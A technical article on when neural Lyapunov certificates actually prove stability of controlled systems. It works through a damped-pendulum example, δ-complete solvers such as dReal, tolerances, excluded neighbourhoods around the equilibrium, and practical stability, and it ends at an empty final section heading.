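# When a neural Lyapunov certificate proves stability: excluded neighbourhoods, solver tolerances and sampled checks

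## What a Lyapunov certificate has to prove

A Lyapunov function is a function of a system's state that proves the system settles at a desired resting state. It has its lowest value at that state and decreases along every path the system can take, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the method in 1892, and control engineers still use it because they can check an inequality at each state instead of solving the equations of motion to follow every path over all time. No general recipe produces a suitable function for a nonlinear system, so since the late 2010s researchers have trained neural networks to find one, often alongside a second network that controls the system. Training yields only a candidate, which becomes a certificate, or proof of stability, once someone shows that the inequality holds at every state in a region and that stability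 follows from it by a theorem. Both steps need particular care at the resting state, where the rate of decrease is zero.

### The closed loop and its equilibrium

A state x is a list of n numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The controller, here a neural network π, reads the state and returns an input u = π(x), such as a torque. The machine and its controller together form a closed loop, a system with no free input. The closed loop follows x′ = f(x) in continuous time and x(t+1) = F(x(t)) in discrete time. A trajectory is the path it takes from a given starting state.

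An equilibrium is a state at which the system stays put. Shifting the coordinates places it at the origin, so that f(0) = 0, or F(0) = 0 in discrete time. Training alone will not make a controller meet this condition. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) enforce it by subtracting the network's output at the goal state, so that the controller returns exactly the equilibrium input there.

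By the chain rule, a smooth function V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·f(x) along a trajectory. In discrete time, the change over one step is V(F(x)) − V(x). Both expressions depend only on the current state, so a check needs no simulation.

"Stable" has several meanings, and a certificate that proves one may not prove another. The definitions below follow Tan and Platzer's *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020). Each comes with the conditions on V that imply the property in continuous time.

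| Property | What trajectories do | Conditions on V |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that a trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it | V(0) = 0; near the origin, V > 0 and ∇V·f ≤ 0 at every other state |
| Asymptotic stability | As above, and every trajectory that starts close enough converges to the origin | As above, with ∇V·f < 0 |
| Exponential stability | Starting close enough, ‖x(t)‖ ≤ a‖x(0)‖e^(−bt) for some positive a and b | k₁‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ k₂‖x‖² and ∇V·f ≤ −k₃V near the origin, with all three constants positive |
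| A set S lies in the region of attraction | Every trajectory that starts in S converges to the origin | The asymptotic conditions on an open set containing S, where S is a closed and bounded sublevel set of V |

Convergence alone does not give stability, since a system can carry nearby states far from the equilibrium before bringing them back. The exponential conditions also give the constants a = √(k₂/k₁) and b = k₃/2. Many neural certificates use a condition of this type. Yang and colleagues, for instance, require V(F(x)) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for a fixed κ > 0, which sets a decay rate for V. Deriving a rate for the distance ‖x‖ also requires the bounds on V.

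### Lyapunov's theorem, premise by premise

Let D be an open set that contains the origin. The theorem for continuous time has four premises:

1. f is locally Lipschitz on D (near any state, the velocities at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between them), and f(0) = 0.
2. V is continuously differentiable on D, and V(0) = 0.
3. V(x) > 0 at every other state of D.
4. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state of D. This is the decrease condition.

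The origin is then asymptotically stable, and every closed and bounded sublevel set {x in D : V(x) ≤ c} lies in its region of attraction.

The proof first establishes stability. For any ε small enough that the closed ball of radius ε lies in D, V has a smallest value α on the ball's surface, and α is positive by premise 3. Since V is continuous and V(0) = 0, there is a smaller radius δ within which V stays below α. A trajectory that starts within δ begins with V below α, and V never rises along it, so it cannot reach the surface. Because the trajectory is continuous, it stays inside the ball.

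Authors sometimes forget that the proof needs V(0) = 0. Without it, an unstable system can meet the other conditions. Tan and Platzer give the example of x′ = x, whose nonzero trajectories go to infinity, with the constant function V = 1, which is positive and never increases. Requiring strict decrease away from the origin does not fix this, because V = 1/(1 + x²) is positive and decreases along every trajectory of the same system except the one that stays at the origin. Tan and Platzer found that a 2020 paper by Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate on the automated synthesis of Lyapunov functions leaves V(0) = 0 out of its list of conditions, although the functions its method produces satisfy it anyway.

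To prove convergence, consider a trajectory that starts in a closed and bounded sublevel set of V. It stays there, so premise 1 ensures that it exists for all time and is unique. V decreases along the trajectory and cannot fall below zero, so it approaches some limit ℓ. If ℓ were positive, the trajectory would remain among states with V between ℓ and c, a closed and bounded set that excludes the origin. The derivative of V along trajectories is continuous and strictly negative on this set, so it has a largest value −γ with γ > 0. V would then decrease at a rate of at least γ forever and eventually become negative, contradicting premise 3. V therefore tends to zero, and the state tends to the origin, the only point where V is zero. This γ exists only if the decrease is strict at every state in the set. If a check skips a ball around the origin, the argument works only down to the levels of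 V that reach into that ball. It then proves only practical stability, which means that trajectories reach a small set around the equilibrium and stay there but may not converge.

The sublevel set matters because trajectories cannot leave it. To leave, a trajectory would have to reach a state where V > c, and premise 4 rules that out. Trajectories can leave a box even if V decreases at every state in it, and nobody has checked the conditions outside the box.

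Discrete time changes the proof more than the statement. V need only be continuous, and V(F(x)) − V(x) < 0 replaces the decrease condition. But a discrete trajectory can jump out of a ball without touching its surface. The proof in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) overlooks this. It takes the set of states in a ball where V ≤ β and infers that no trajectory leaves this set because V decreases, but the next state could land outside the ball at a point where V is also low. The theorem still holds because F is continuous and F(0) = 0, so for small enough β a single step cannot carry a state in this set out of the ball. This argument fails for a region of attraction of useful size, where the jumps must be checked separately.

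*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) gives a condition under which trajectories stay in the region where V decreases. Let X be a box on which V decreases, and take a larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the shell between the two boxes. A trajectory that starts in X with V below c* stays in X, because V decreases at each step and entering the shell would require V to be at least c*.

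Yang and colleagues certify a larger region, the intersection of the box with the sublevel set. For every state in the box with V < ρ, they check that V decreases and that the next state is also in the box. In their example, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) on the square [−1, 1]² with V = ‖x‖², the whole square qualifies, whereas the largest sublevel set inside it is the unit disc. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the continuous-time counterpart, which requires that the velocity not point out of the box wherever the box's boundary cuts through the sublevel set.

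### Training a candidate and searching for violations

The usual way to obtain a neural certificate comes from *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019). V is a network with tanh activations, which are smooth, so ∇V exists. The controller starts out as the standard optimal controller for the linearised system. A learner samples states x₁, …, x_N and uses gradient descent to lower the "Lyapunov risk", which is the average of max(−V(xᵢ), 0) + max(∇V(xᵢ)·f(xᵢ), 0) over the samples, plus V(0)². The risk can reach zero while violations remain between the samples, so a second program, the falsifier, searches the whole region except a small ball around the origin for a state with V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0. The falsifier uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints over the real numbers. Any state it returns is added to the training set, and the learner resumes. Some of these states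 are spurious, because a δ-sat result means only that a violation exists once the constraints are loosened by δ. The loop ends when the solver returns unsat, which means that the searched set contains no violation. The inverted pendulum took 500 samples and 430 iterations, and a three-link model of a balancing humanoid took 1,000 samples and 4,000 iterations.

Later work keeps this division of labour but changes how V is built and checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli choose network architectures for which V(0) = 0 and V > 0 elsewhere by construction. One architecture sets V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed factors. That leaves only the decrease condition to verify, which they do with mixed-integer programming. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, build V from ReLU units, which makes it affine on each of many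 polyhedra, and check the polyhedra in parallel.

### The damped pendulum

A system small enough to check by hand shows what these programs are up against. Let x₁ be the angle of a pendulum from its hanging position and x₂ its angular velocity:

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = −sin x₁ − x₂.

The term −x₂ is damping, which one can read as friction or as the torque from a controller. The candidate is

V(x) = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

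V is a quadratic rather than a neural network, but a verifier has to check the same inequality for either. Tan and Platzer use half this function for the linearised pendulum, and their bounds give ½‖x‖² ≤ V ≤ 2‖x‖², so V is positive away from the origin. V includes the cross term x₁x₂ so that it strictly decreases. The mechanical energy, x₂²/2 + 1 − cos x₁, lacks this term, and its rate of change is −x₂², which is zero whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, at any angle. A verifier that requires strict decrease would therefore reject the energy, though it can still be used to prove convergence through LaSalle's theorem, an extension of Lyapunov's that rules out trajectories remaining where the rate is zero.

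The rate of change of V works out as

∇V·f = (3x₁ + x₂)x₂ + (x₁ + 2x₂)(−sin x₁ − x₂) = −‖x‖² + (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − sin x₁).

Since |x₁ − sin x₁| ≤ |x₁|³/6, the last product is at most 0.38‖x‖⁴ in magnitude, which alters the rate by less than half a per cent at a distance of 0.1 from the origin. Near the equilibrium, V therefore falls at a rate of about ‖x‖². The margin, meaning how far V's rate of change lies below zero, is about 10⁻² at distance 0.1, 10⁻⁶ at distance 0.001 and 10⁻¹² at distance 10⁻⁶.

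The margin shrinks to zero at the origin whichever V is chosen. A smooth V has its minimum there, so its gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the distance from the origin, and so does f near the equilibrium. Their product therefore shrinks at least with the square of the distance. If V is built from ReLU units, its gradient is constant on each polyhedron, so the margin can shrink more slowly, in proportion to the distance.

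V decreases strictly at every state of the box |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 2.5 except the origin. For a fixed angle x₁, the rate of change of V is highest at x₂ = x₁ − sin x₁, where it equals (x₁ − sin x₁)² − x₁ sin x₁. This is negative whenever 0 < |x₁| ≤ 2. At x₁ = 0 the rate is −x₂², which is negative unless x₂ = 0. The example is useful because V is a true Lyapunov function, so any failure to verify it is due to the method.

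The same box shows why the claim must be limited to a sublevel set. The smallest value of V on its boundary is 5, at the states (2, −1) and (−2, 1), so every sublevel set with c below 5 lies inside the box and in the region of attraction. The state (2, 2.4) is also in the box, and V there is 16.56 and decreasing. But the angle is increasing, so a trajectory that starts there leaves the box at once. The pendulum swings over the top with an angular velocity of about 0.9 and comes to rest a full turn away, at x₁ = 2π.

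Some published claims go beyond this limit. Yarbrough and colleagues aim to prove asymptotic stability throughout a polytope from positivity and decrease on that polytope. The pendulum meets both conditions on its box, so conditions of this kind support the claim only for a sublevel set inside the polytope. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) makes a safer claim in its example of an iron ball held at a set height, where the estimated region of attraction is a sublevel set contained in the set where V decreases.

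### Four questions to ask of a certificate

A verifier may check the decrease condition on a whole box, a box with a hole in it, or a ring. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses random rings c₁ < V(x) < c₂, which exclude the equilibrium and the region around it where V(x) ≤ c₁.

In their introductory example, Li and colleagues accept a candidate if V(F(x)) − 0.9V(x) stays below a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance is positive so that the inequality can hold at the equilibrium, where the left side is zero. It is harmless far from the equilibrium, but at a distance of 0.001 it equals the pendulum's entire margin.

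The theorem is about real numbers, but most verifiers, and the computer that will run the controller, use rounded arithmetic. Yarbrough and colleagues leave a cube reaching 10⁻⁶ from the origin in each coordinate out of the check, because floating-point tolerances make it infeasible to exclude the origin alone.

The region-of-attraction theorem of Ledesma Martin and Pauli assumes that V decreases at every state of the box except the origin. The theorem and the check are both sound, but the verifier skips a small neighbourhood of the origin, so the check does not prove this assumption. They say that such a check can support practical stability but does not establish asymptotic stability.

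## Checking the decrease condition with a tolerance, and why it fails at the equilibrium

dReal, the solver in the training loop of Chang and colleagues, searches for violations of the decrease condition with a tolerance δ, and readers of such certificates often suspect that the tolerance makes the proof approximate. It does not. Its cost is false alarms, and at the equilibrium no choice of δ removes them.

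### The violation query and its two answers

For the pendulum, the rate of change of V is R(x) = −‖x‖² + (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − sin x₁). The violation query is whether the box |x₁| ≤ 2, |x₂| ≤ 2.5 contains a state x ≠ 0 with R(x) ≥ 0. The right answer is no, as the hand calculation showed.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers decide such questions. Some, such as Z3, are exact, but *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out that Z3 handles no functions beyond polynomials. It therefore cannot handle the pendulum's sine or the tanh units of a typical neural V. No exact solver can cover every such case, because the general problem is undecidable once formulas may contain sine.

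Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made the problem decidable by demanding less of the solver. The user fixes a δ > 0 and a bounded box, and the solver must return one of two answers:

- **unsat**: the formula has no solution in the box;
- **δ-sat**: the formula has a solution once its constraints are loosened by δ.

Loosening a formula starts with turning every constraint into an equation. The constraint R(x) ≥ 0 becomes R(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from zero up to some bound. The loosened version requires only |R(x) − v| ≤ δ, so R may be as low as −δ. A formula may therefore have no solution while its loosened version has one. In that case, the solver may correctly report either that the formula has no solution or that the loosened version has one.

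They proved that an algorithm can always reach one of these answers for a wide class of functions, including sines, exponentials and their compositions. The problem is NP-complete for those functions, so the running time can still increase sharply as the formula grows.

### Boxes and enclosures

dReal works with intervals. An enclosure of R on a box is an interval that contains the value of R at every state in the box, and possibly more. The solver computes it by applying each operation to intervals instead of numbers: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d], and similar rules cover products, sines and the rest. The search then runs as follows.

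1. Take a box from the list, which at first holds only the full region.
2. Prune it, which means cutting away any part whose enclosure shows that a constraint fails throughout that part.
3. If nothing is left, go on to the next box.
4. If the remainder is wider than a preset precision, split it in two and put both halves on the list.
5. If it is narrower, stop and return δ-sat.

When the list is empty, the solver returns unsat. The precision in steps 4 and 5 must be fine enough that no function in the formula varies by δ or more within one box.

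Given the constraint x − y² = 0 with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4], the solver can prune y's interval to [0, 2], because for y in [2, 4] the left side lies in [−15, −2], which does not contain zero. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2014) gives a complete run for the pair y = x and y = x², with x in [1.5, 2] and y in [1, 2]. The solver splits x at 1.7 and discards the upper part, where x² is at least 2.89 but y is at most 2. It then discards [1.6, 1.7] and [1.5, 1.6] for the same reason and returns unsat because nothing remains.

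For the pendulum, on the box where both coordinates run from 0.5 to 0.6, interval arithmetic bounds −x₁² and −x₂² each within [−0.36, −0.25], x₁ + 2x₂ within [1.5, 1.8], and x₁ − sin x₁ within [−0.065, 0.121]. These bounds put R in [−0.84, −0.28], while its true range is about [−0.66, −0.47]. The computed interval is wider because interval arithmetic treats x₁ and sin x₁ as if they could vary independently. The upper end of the computed interval is still negative, so the box contains no violation and the solver drops it.

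### Why unsat is exact

If the solver returns unsat, R(x) < 0 holds exactly at every state of the set in the query. Splitting a box loses no states, and pruning removes only states where an enclosure has ruled out a violation. A violating state would therefore remain in some box at every stage, so the list of boxes could never become empty and the solver could not return unsat.

This argument does not depend on the tolerance, which only determines when the solver stops processing a box that it can neither discard nor usefully split. Chang and colleagues note, in a remark that readers seem to miss, that the choice of δ does not affect the guarantee. They choose a small δ only to get fewer spurious counterexamples.

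Calling Z3's verification "exact" and dReal's "numerical" can therefore mislead. An unsat answer means the same thing from either solver. When the check fails, however, a solution from Z3 is a real violation, while one from dReal may not be.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes Lyapunov functions, which solvers or the proof assistant Lean then check. The paper lists δ-satisfiability among the relaxations its method avoids, along with Taylor approximations and excluded neighbourhoods. That term fits only a δ-sat answer, and the paper's procedure correctly treats an unsat answer from dReal as a proof. A δ-sat answer neither verifies nor refutes the condition, so the procedure passes the unchanged statement to Lean. The paper also reports that existing benchmarks accept δ-sat answers, which do not prove the condition, whatever the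 size of δ.

All this assumes that the solver computes its enclosures correctly. Rounding can make them wrong, and Gao, Kong and Clarke found a standard C library that returned a sine larger than 10⁵³ in one rounding mode. They therefore recorded each run that ended in unsat as a tree of claims that the constraints fail on particular boxes, which a separate, simpler program could recheck. This checker could not confirm some of the unsat answers because it could not prove every fact about nonlinear functions that the solver had used.

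### No enclosure at the origin is strictly negative

dReal should return unsat for the pendulum query, but it cannot do so on the full box. One reason is that the origin satisfies the loosened formula. The condition x ≠ 0, written as ‖x‖² > 0, loosens to ‖x‖² > −δ, which holds at the origin. The condition R(x) ≥ −δ also holds there, because R(0) = 0. So δ-sat is a correct answer for every δ > 0. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, make the same observation about the inequality they use to prove stability close to the equilibrium.

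The rules also allow the solver to return unsat, which would be correct, but the algorithm cannot reach that answer. An enclosure contains the value of R at every state in the box, so if the box contains the origin, the enclosure contains zero and the solver cannot discard the box. On the square |x₁| ≤ h, |x₂| ≤ h, interval arithmetic gives an enclosure of about [−8h², 6h²]. Halving h divides both ends by four, but the upper end stays positive. Even the exact range of R would have zero as its upper end. Splitting the square through the origin does not help, because the boxes are closed and all four pieces keep the origin as a corner.

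The solver can eliminate boxes that are near the origin but don't contain it by splitting them into small enough pieces. At a distance d from the origin, R is about −d², while the excess width of the enclosure grows with d times the width of the box, so a box must be narrower than a few tenths of d before the solver can drop it. Boxes nearer the origin must therefore be smaller, and the box that contains the origin always remains.

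The standard advice for a δ-sat answer also fails here. When the aim is to prove a theorem, Gao, Avigad and Clarke suggest trying again with a smaller δ. A small enough δ removes a false alarm at any state where R is strictly negative, but no δ is small enough to remove the one at the origin.

They also argue that a δ-sat answer is informative in itself, because a system that would become unsafe under a tiny perturbation can hardly count as safe. This is a good argument for questions such as whether a vehicle can reach a wall. It does not apply to the decrease condition at the equilibrium, where every system gives δ-sat, including the most strongly stable ones.

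Published explanations for excluding a ball around the equilibrium often give a different cause. Chang and colleagues mention numerical problems such as arithmetic underflow (numbers too small for the computer to represent), and *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) repeats that reason. Underflow cannot be the main cause, because the failure described above would occur even in exact arithmetic, and in double precision ‖x‖² underflows only at distances of around 10⁻¹⁵⁴. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* gives a closer explanation, the solver's conservatism, but even a solver with perfect enclosures would fail at the origin.

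### How δ limits the size of the ball

The loosened pendulum query holds wherever R(x) ≥ −δ. Near the origin R(x) is about −‖x‖², so this region is roughly a disc of radius √δ. The solver may raise a false alarm at any state within about 0.03 of the origin when δ = 10⁻³, and within about 0.003 when δ = 10⁻⁵.

The usual fix is to exclude a ball of radius ρ by adding the constraint ‖x‖² ≥ ρ² to the query, though this weakens what the certificate proves. Chang and colleagues use a query of this form, writing ε for ρ². The solver also loosens the new constraint, to ‖x‖² ≥ ρ² − δ. For the loosened query to have no solution near the origin, ρ² − δ must exceed δ, so ρ must be larger than √(2δ), which is 0.045 for δ = 10⁻³ and 0.0045 for δ = 10⁻⁵. Chang and colleagues' rule that δ should be much smaller than ε satisfies this condition by a wide margin. A ball of radius 10⁻⁶ would need a δ below 5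 × 10⁻¹³.

The solver does not loosen bounds on the variables, so a user who excludes a small square instead of a disc, and covers the rest of the region with a few rectangular boxes, needs only ρ > √δ.

Checking that V is positive has the same problem. The solver loosens the violation condition V(x) ≤ 0 to V(x) ≤ δ, and for the pendulum's V this holds in some directions up to a distance of 1.2√δ from the equilibrium, slightly further than for the decrease condition.

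The numbers also depend on the scale of V. Multiplying V by 100 multiplies R by 100 and leaves the exact condition unchanged, but it shrinks the disc of possible false alarms as much as dividing δ by 100 would. Readers therefore can't tell much from δ about how close to the equilibrium the solver can work unless they also know the scale of V.

Such false alarms occur in practice. In *LyZNet*, a tool for learning and verifying neural Lyapunov functions, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) try to confirm that the nonlinear part of the dynamics contributes at most r‖x‖² to the rate of change of a quadratic V, for a suitable constant r. The inequality holds near the origin because the contribution shrinks faster than ‖x‖² there, but dReal still returns a counterexample because both sides are zero at the origin.

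Dividing the rate by a quantity that shrinks equally fast makes the radius independent of δ. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, divides it by V‖x‖^(d−1), where d is the degree of the leading term of f at the origin. The pendulum has a linear leading term, so d = 1 and the quotient is R/V. Near the origin, this quotient lies between about −1.45 and −0.55 in every direction, so loosening the query by 10⁻³ does not change the result. The quotient is 0/0 at the origin, so Liu uses the solver only outside a small ball around it and covers the inside with a separate argument.

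### The same failure in bound propagation

Neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use bound propagation instead of a δ of this kind. On a given box, they bound each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions and propagate these bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives a linear function a·x + b that is at least R(x) at every state in the box. If this function is negative throughout the box, so is R. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the bounds or splits the box and tries again.

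At the origin, the linear upper bound a·x + b equals b and R equals zero, so b cannot be negative. Yarbrough and colleagues make this observation about the bounds in Hyperlyve, and it applies to any method that computes valid upper bounds. Better brackets and smaller boxes bring b closer to zero but never below it. A verifier that must show R < 0 on a box containing the origin will either report the origin as a counterexample or keep splitting until it times out.

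### Margins that shrink with the distance instead of its square

If V is made of ReLU units, its decrease margin shrinks more slowly near the origin, which eases the problem but doesn't remove it. Such a V is affine on each of a set of polyhedra. An affine function has no strict minimum inside a polyhedron, so the origin must be a corner of the polyhedra around it, and V must come to a point there.

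The linearised pendulum, x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂, shows the difference. The norm √(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) is between about 0.7 and 1.2 times the ordinary distance from the origin, and in coordinates where it is the usual length, trajectories spiral evenly inwards. Let V be the function whose sublevel sets are regular octagons in these coordinates, scaled so that V is the distance from the centre to the middle of each side. Its rate of change then lies between −0.86V and −0.14V. Hexagons would not work because the rate reaches zero at their corners. The table compares how far from the origin a query loosened by δ can still produce false alarms.

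| δ | Quadratic V | Octagonal V |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 | 0.00008 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0003 | 0.0000008 |

At a distance of 10⁻⁶ the octagonal V has a margin of at least about 10⁻⁷, against 10⁻¹² for the quadratic.

This helps explain why Hyperlyve can exclude a cube of only 10⁻⁶, which Yarbrough and colleagues report is two to four orders of magnitude smaller than the regions other verifiers exclude. Their own explanation is that the gradient is constant on each polyhedron, so bound propagation has to bound only f, rather than the product of f and a second nonlinear function, and the resulting bounds are tighter. Because the polyhedra are usually slanted, the box around one can be much larger than the polyhedron itself. When a bound is inconclusive, Hyperlyve therefore first solves a small linear program to evaluate it on the polyhedron alone, and splits the box only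 if that fails. Hyperlyve still has to exclude a neighbourhood of the origin, because a linear margin is zero there.

### Which way a tolerance points

The decrease condition itself can also include a tolerance τ > 0, whose sign determines whether the condition is stricter or looser. One version requires the rate of change to be at most −τ, while the other accepts any rate up to +τ.

Requiring the function's rate of change to be at most −τ is safe because it implies strict decrease. Liu and colleagues use this requirement in their 2023 paper. On the shell where their learned function lies between two levels c₁ and c₂, they verify that it falls at a rate of at least ε. This proves strict decrease there and also bounds the time a trajectory can spend in the shell by (c₂ − c₁)/ε. The requirement cannot hold near the equilibrium, where the rate approaches zero, so the check fails there and the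 user knows that something remains to be proved. dReal's δ works in the same direction, because the solver loosens the violation it searches for rather than the condition being proved. It is certain to return unsat only if the rate is below −δ throughout the region.

A check that accepts rates of change of V up to +τ can certify an unstable system. An example is x′ = 0.001x − x³ on the interval [−1, 1], with V = x². The rate of change of V is 0.002x² − 2x⁴, which never exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a check with τ = 10⁻⁶ accepts V on the whole interval. Yet the origin is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere in the interval converges to x ≈ 0.032 or x ≈ −0.032. If the check instead requires a rate of at most −10⁻⁶, it fails at every state within 0.037 of the origin, including both of these equilibria.

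The problem is worse when V is small. For the unstable system x′ = x, the candidate V = 4 × 10⁻⁷x² rises at a rate of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ on the same interval, so it passes a check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

A positive tolerance is harmless if it shrinks along with the margin. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, considers networks trained to satisfy ∇V·f = −ω(x), where ω is a chosen function, positive away from the origin. Training leaves a residual r(x) = ∇V·f + ω(x). If r(x) ≤ εω(x) with ε < 1, then ∇V·f ≤ −(1 − ε)ω(x), so V strictly decreases at every state but the origin. A uniform bound |r(x)| ≤ δ doesn't guarantee this, however small δ is, because ω falls below δ near the origin. Liu's example is the system x′ = −x with ω = x². The residual δ ln 2/|ln|x|| stays below δ for |x| < ½ and vanishes at the origin, but so slowly that its integral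 along every nonzero trajectory is infinite, and the uniform bound then puts no limit on the error in V. The condition r(x) ≤ εω(x) is sound, but it is no easier to verify at the equilibrium, where both sides are zero.

Li and colleagues' introductory example adds a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁶ to a condition with a built-in decay factor, V(F(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as a trajectory stays in the verified region, V falls at every step that starts with V above 10⁻⁵, and it eventually approaches or drops below that level. With V = ‖x‖², trajectories therefore approach or enter a ball of radius about 0.003 around the equilibrium, but the condition does not force them to converge to the equilibrium itself.

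## What is proved when a small ball is left out

A verifier that skips a small ball around the equilibrium can still prove practical stability. Trajectories end up in a set whose size depends on both the radius of the ball and the level sets of V.

### Entering a small set and staying there

As in Lyapunov's theorem, let f be locally Lipschitz and V continuously differentiable on an open set D. Choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and suppose that

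1. the sublevel set {V ≤ c₂} is closed and bounded;
2. for some γ > 0, ∇V·f ≤ −γ at every state with c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂.

Every trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c₂} then enters {V ≤ c₁} within time (c₂ − c₁)/γ and never leaves it.

V decreases along trajectories at a rate of at least γ while it is between c₁ and c₂. So, as in Lyapunov's theorem, a trajectory that starts in {V ≤ c₂} exists for all time and never leaves that set, and if it enters {V ≤ c₁}, it stays there. Until V reaches c₁, it is at most c₂ − γt at time t, so it reaches c₁ by time (c₂ − c₁)/γ.

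A check outside a ball establishes premise 2 if V is below c₁ throughout the ball, because the set {V ≤ c₁} then contains the ball and the verifier has checked every state between the two levels. The constant γ exists here as it does in Lyapunov's proof of convergence, and the verifier needs to supply its value only for the time bound. The theorem does not assume that V(0) = 0 or f(0) = 0, or that V has a particular sign inside the ball.

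For the pendulum, V = xᵀPx, where P has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) and eigenvalues of about 1.809 and 0.691. The maximum of V on a ball of radius 0.01 is 1.809 × 10⁻⁴, so that is the lowest usable c₁. The final set {V ≤ c₁} is then an ellipse that touches the ball along one axis and extends to 0.01 × √(1.809/0.691) ≈ 0.016 along the other. For any quadratic V, the final set extends to the excluded radius times the square root of the ratio of P's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. That factor is about 1.6 here, but if the ratio were 10,000, an excluded radius of 0.01 would give a final set extending to 1.

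The theorem's time bound is crude. The pendulum's margin at the inner edge of the shell is about 10⁻⁴, so the bound from V = 4.9 is about 49,000 units of time. If V decreases at a rate at least proportional to its value, so that ∇V·f ≤ −κV between the levels, the entry time is at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. The pendulum satisfies this condition with κ = 0.24 throughout {V ≤ 4.9}, which lowers the bound to 43.

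A neural V has no eigenvalues to use, so the user needs two further bounds, one on the largest value of V on the ball, which fixes c₁, and one on how far {V ≤ c₁} extends. Both are ordinary verifier queries that tolerate some numerical error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes one such query, in which the verifier shows that a ball lies inside a level set by splitting the box around the ball, discarding the pieces outside the ball, and bounding V on the rest.

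Without these queries, a decrease of V outside the excluded ball does not by itself prove, in general, that the ball is the final set. *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data* (Tacchi, Lian and Jones, 2024) includes a lemma that trajectories from a sublevel set converge to a set A if V decreases everywhere outside A. This requires a further assumption, for instance that A is a sublevel set of V. Otherwise the unchecked dynamics inside A can carry a state from where V is low to where V is high. The trajectory can then leave A, travel around the outside while V falls, re-enter where V is low, and repeat this forever. The theorem built on the lemma still holds, because it assumes that A already lies in the region of attraction, so a trajectory only has to reach A once.

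### What can hide in the ball

Consider the system

x₁′ = μx₁ − x₂ − x₁‖x‖²,  x₂′ = x₁ + μx₂ − x₂‖x‖²,

with V = ‖x‖² and μ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. The rate of change of V is 2‖x‖²(μ − ‖x‖²), which is negative wherever ‖x‖ exceeds √μ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. An exact check of every state outside radius 10⁻⁶ therefore passes. Yet V increases at every nonzero state within 5 × 10⁻⁷ of the origin, so the origin is unstable. Every trajectory except the one at rest there approaches the circle of radius 5 × 10⁻⁷ and goes round it forever, once every 2π units of time. The theorem's conclusion holds for this system, since trajectories do enter the ball of radius 10⁻⁶ and stay in it.

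One could object that the instability is too weak to matter. A small disturbance at the origin takes 4 × 10¹² time units to grow by a factor of e, which is more than 100,000 years if the unit is a second. The decrease just outside the ball is also only about 10⁻²⁴, so a solver with any ordinary tolerance would report a possible violation.

A small change to the system answers both objections. Let

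x₁′ = −x₂ − g(x)x₁,  x₂′ = x₁ − g(x)x₂,  with g(x) = (‖x‖² − μ)/(‖x‖² + μ).

V now changes at the rate −2gV. Outside radius 10⁻⁶, g is at least 0.6, so V satisfies the exponential decrease condition ∇V·f ≤ −1.2V. At the origin g = −1, and small disturbances double about every 0.7 units of time. Trajectories again end up on the circle of radius 5 × 10⁻⁷. At distances much larger than 10⁻⁶, g is very close to 1, and a simulation would show an ordinary stable spiral.

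The velocity field of this second system bends sharply on a scale of 10⁻⁶, though it is not especially steep, so a bound on the curvature of f would rule this system out. A ReLU controller has no such bound, because its kinks can lie arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

The excluded ball can also contain a more ordinary fault. Suppose a trained controller's output is slightly wrong at the origin, so that the system is x′ = −(x − b) with b = 5 × 10⁻⁷. With V = x², the decrease condition holds wherever |x| > b, so the check outside radius 10⁻⁶ passes, even though the system comes to rest at b and the origin is not an equilibrium. Detecting any of these faults requires a separate argument about the inside of the ball, such as the bound Liu applies there.

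### ε-stability and ε-Lyapunov functions

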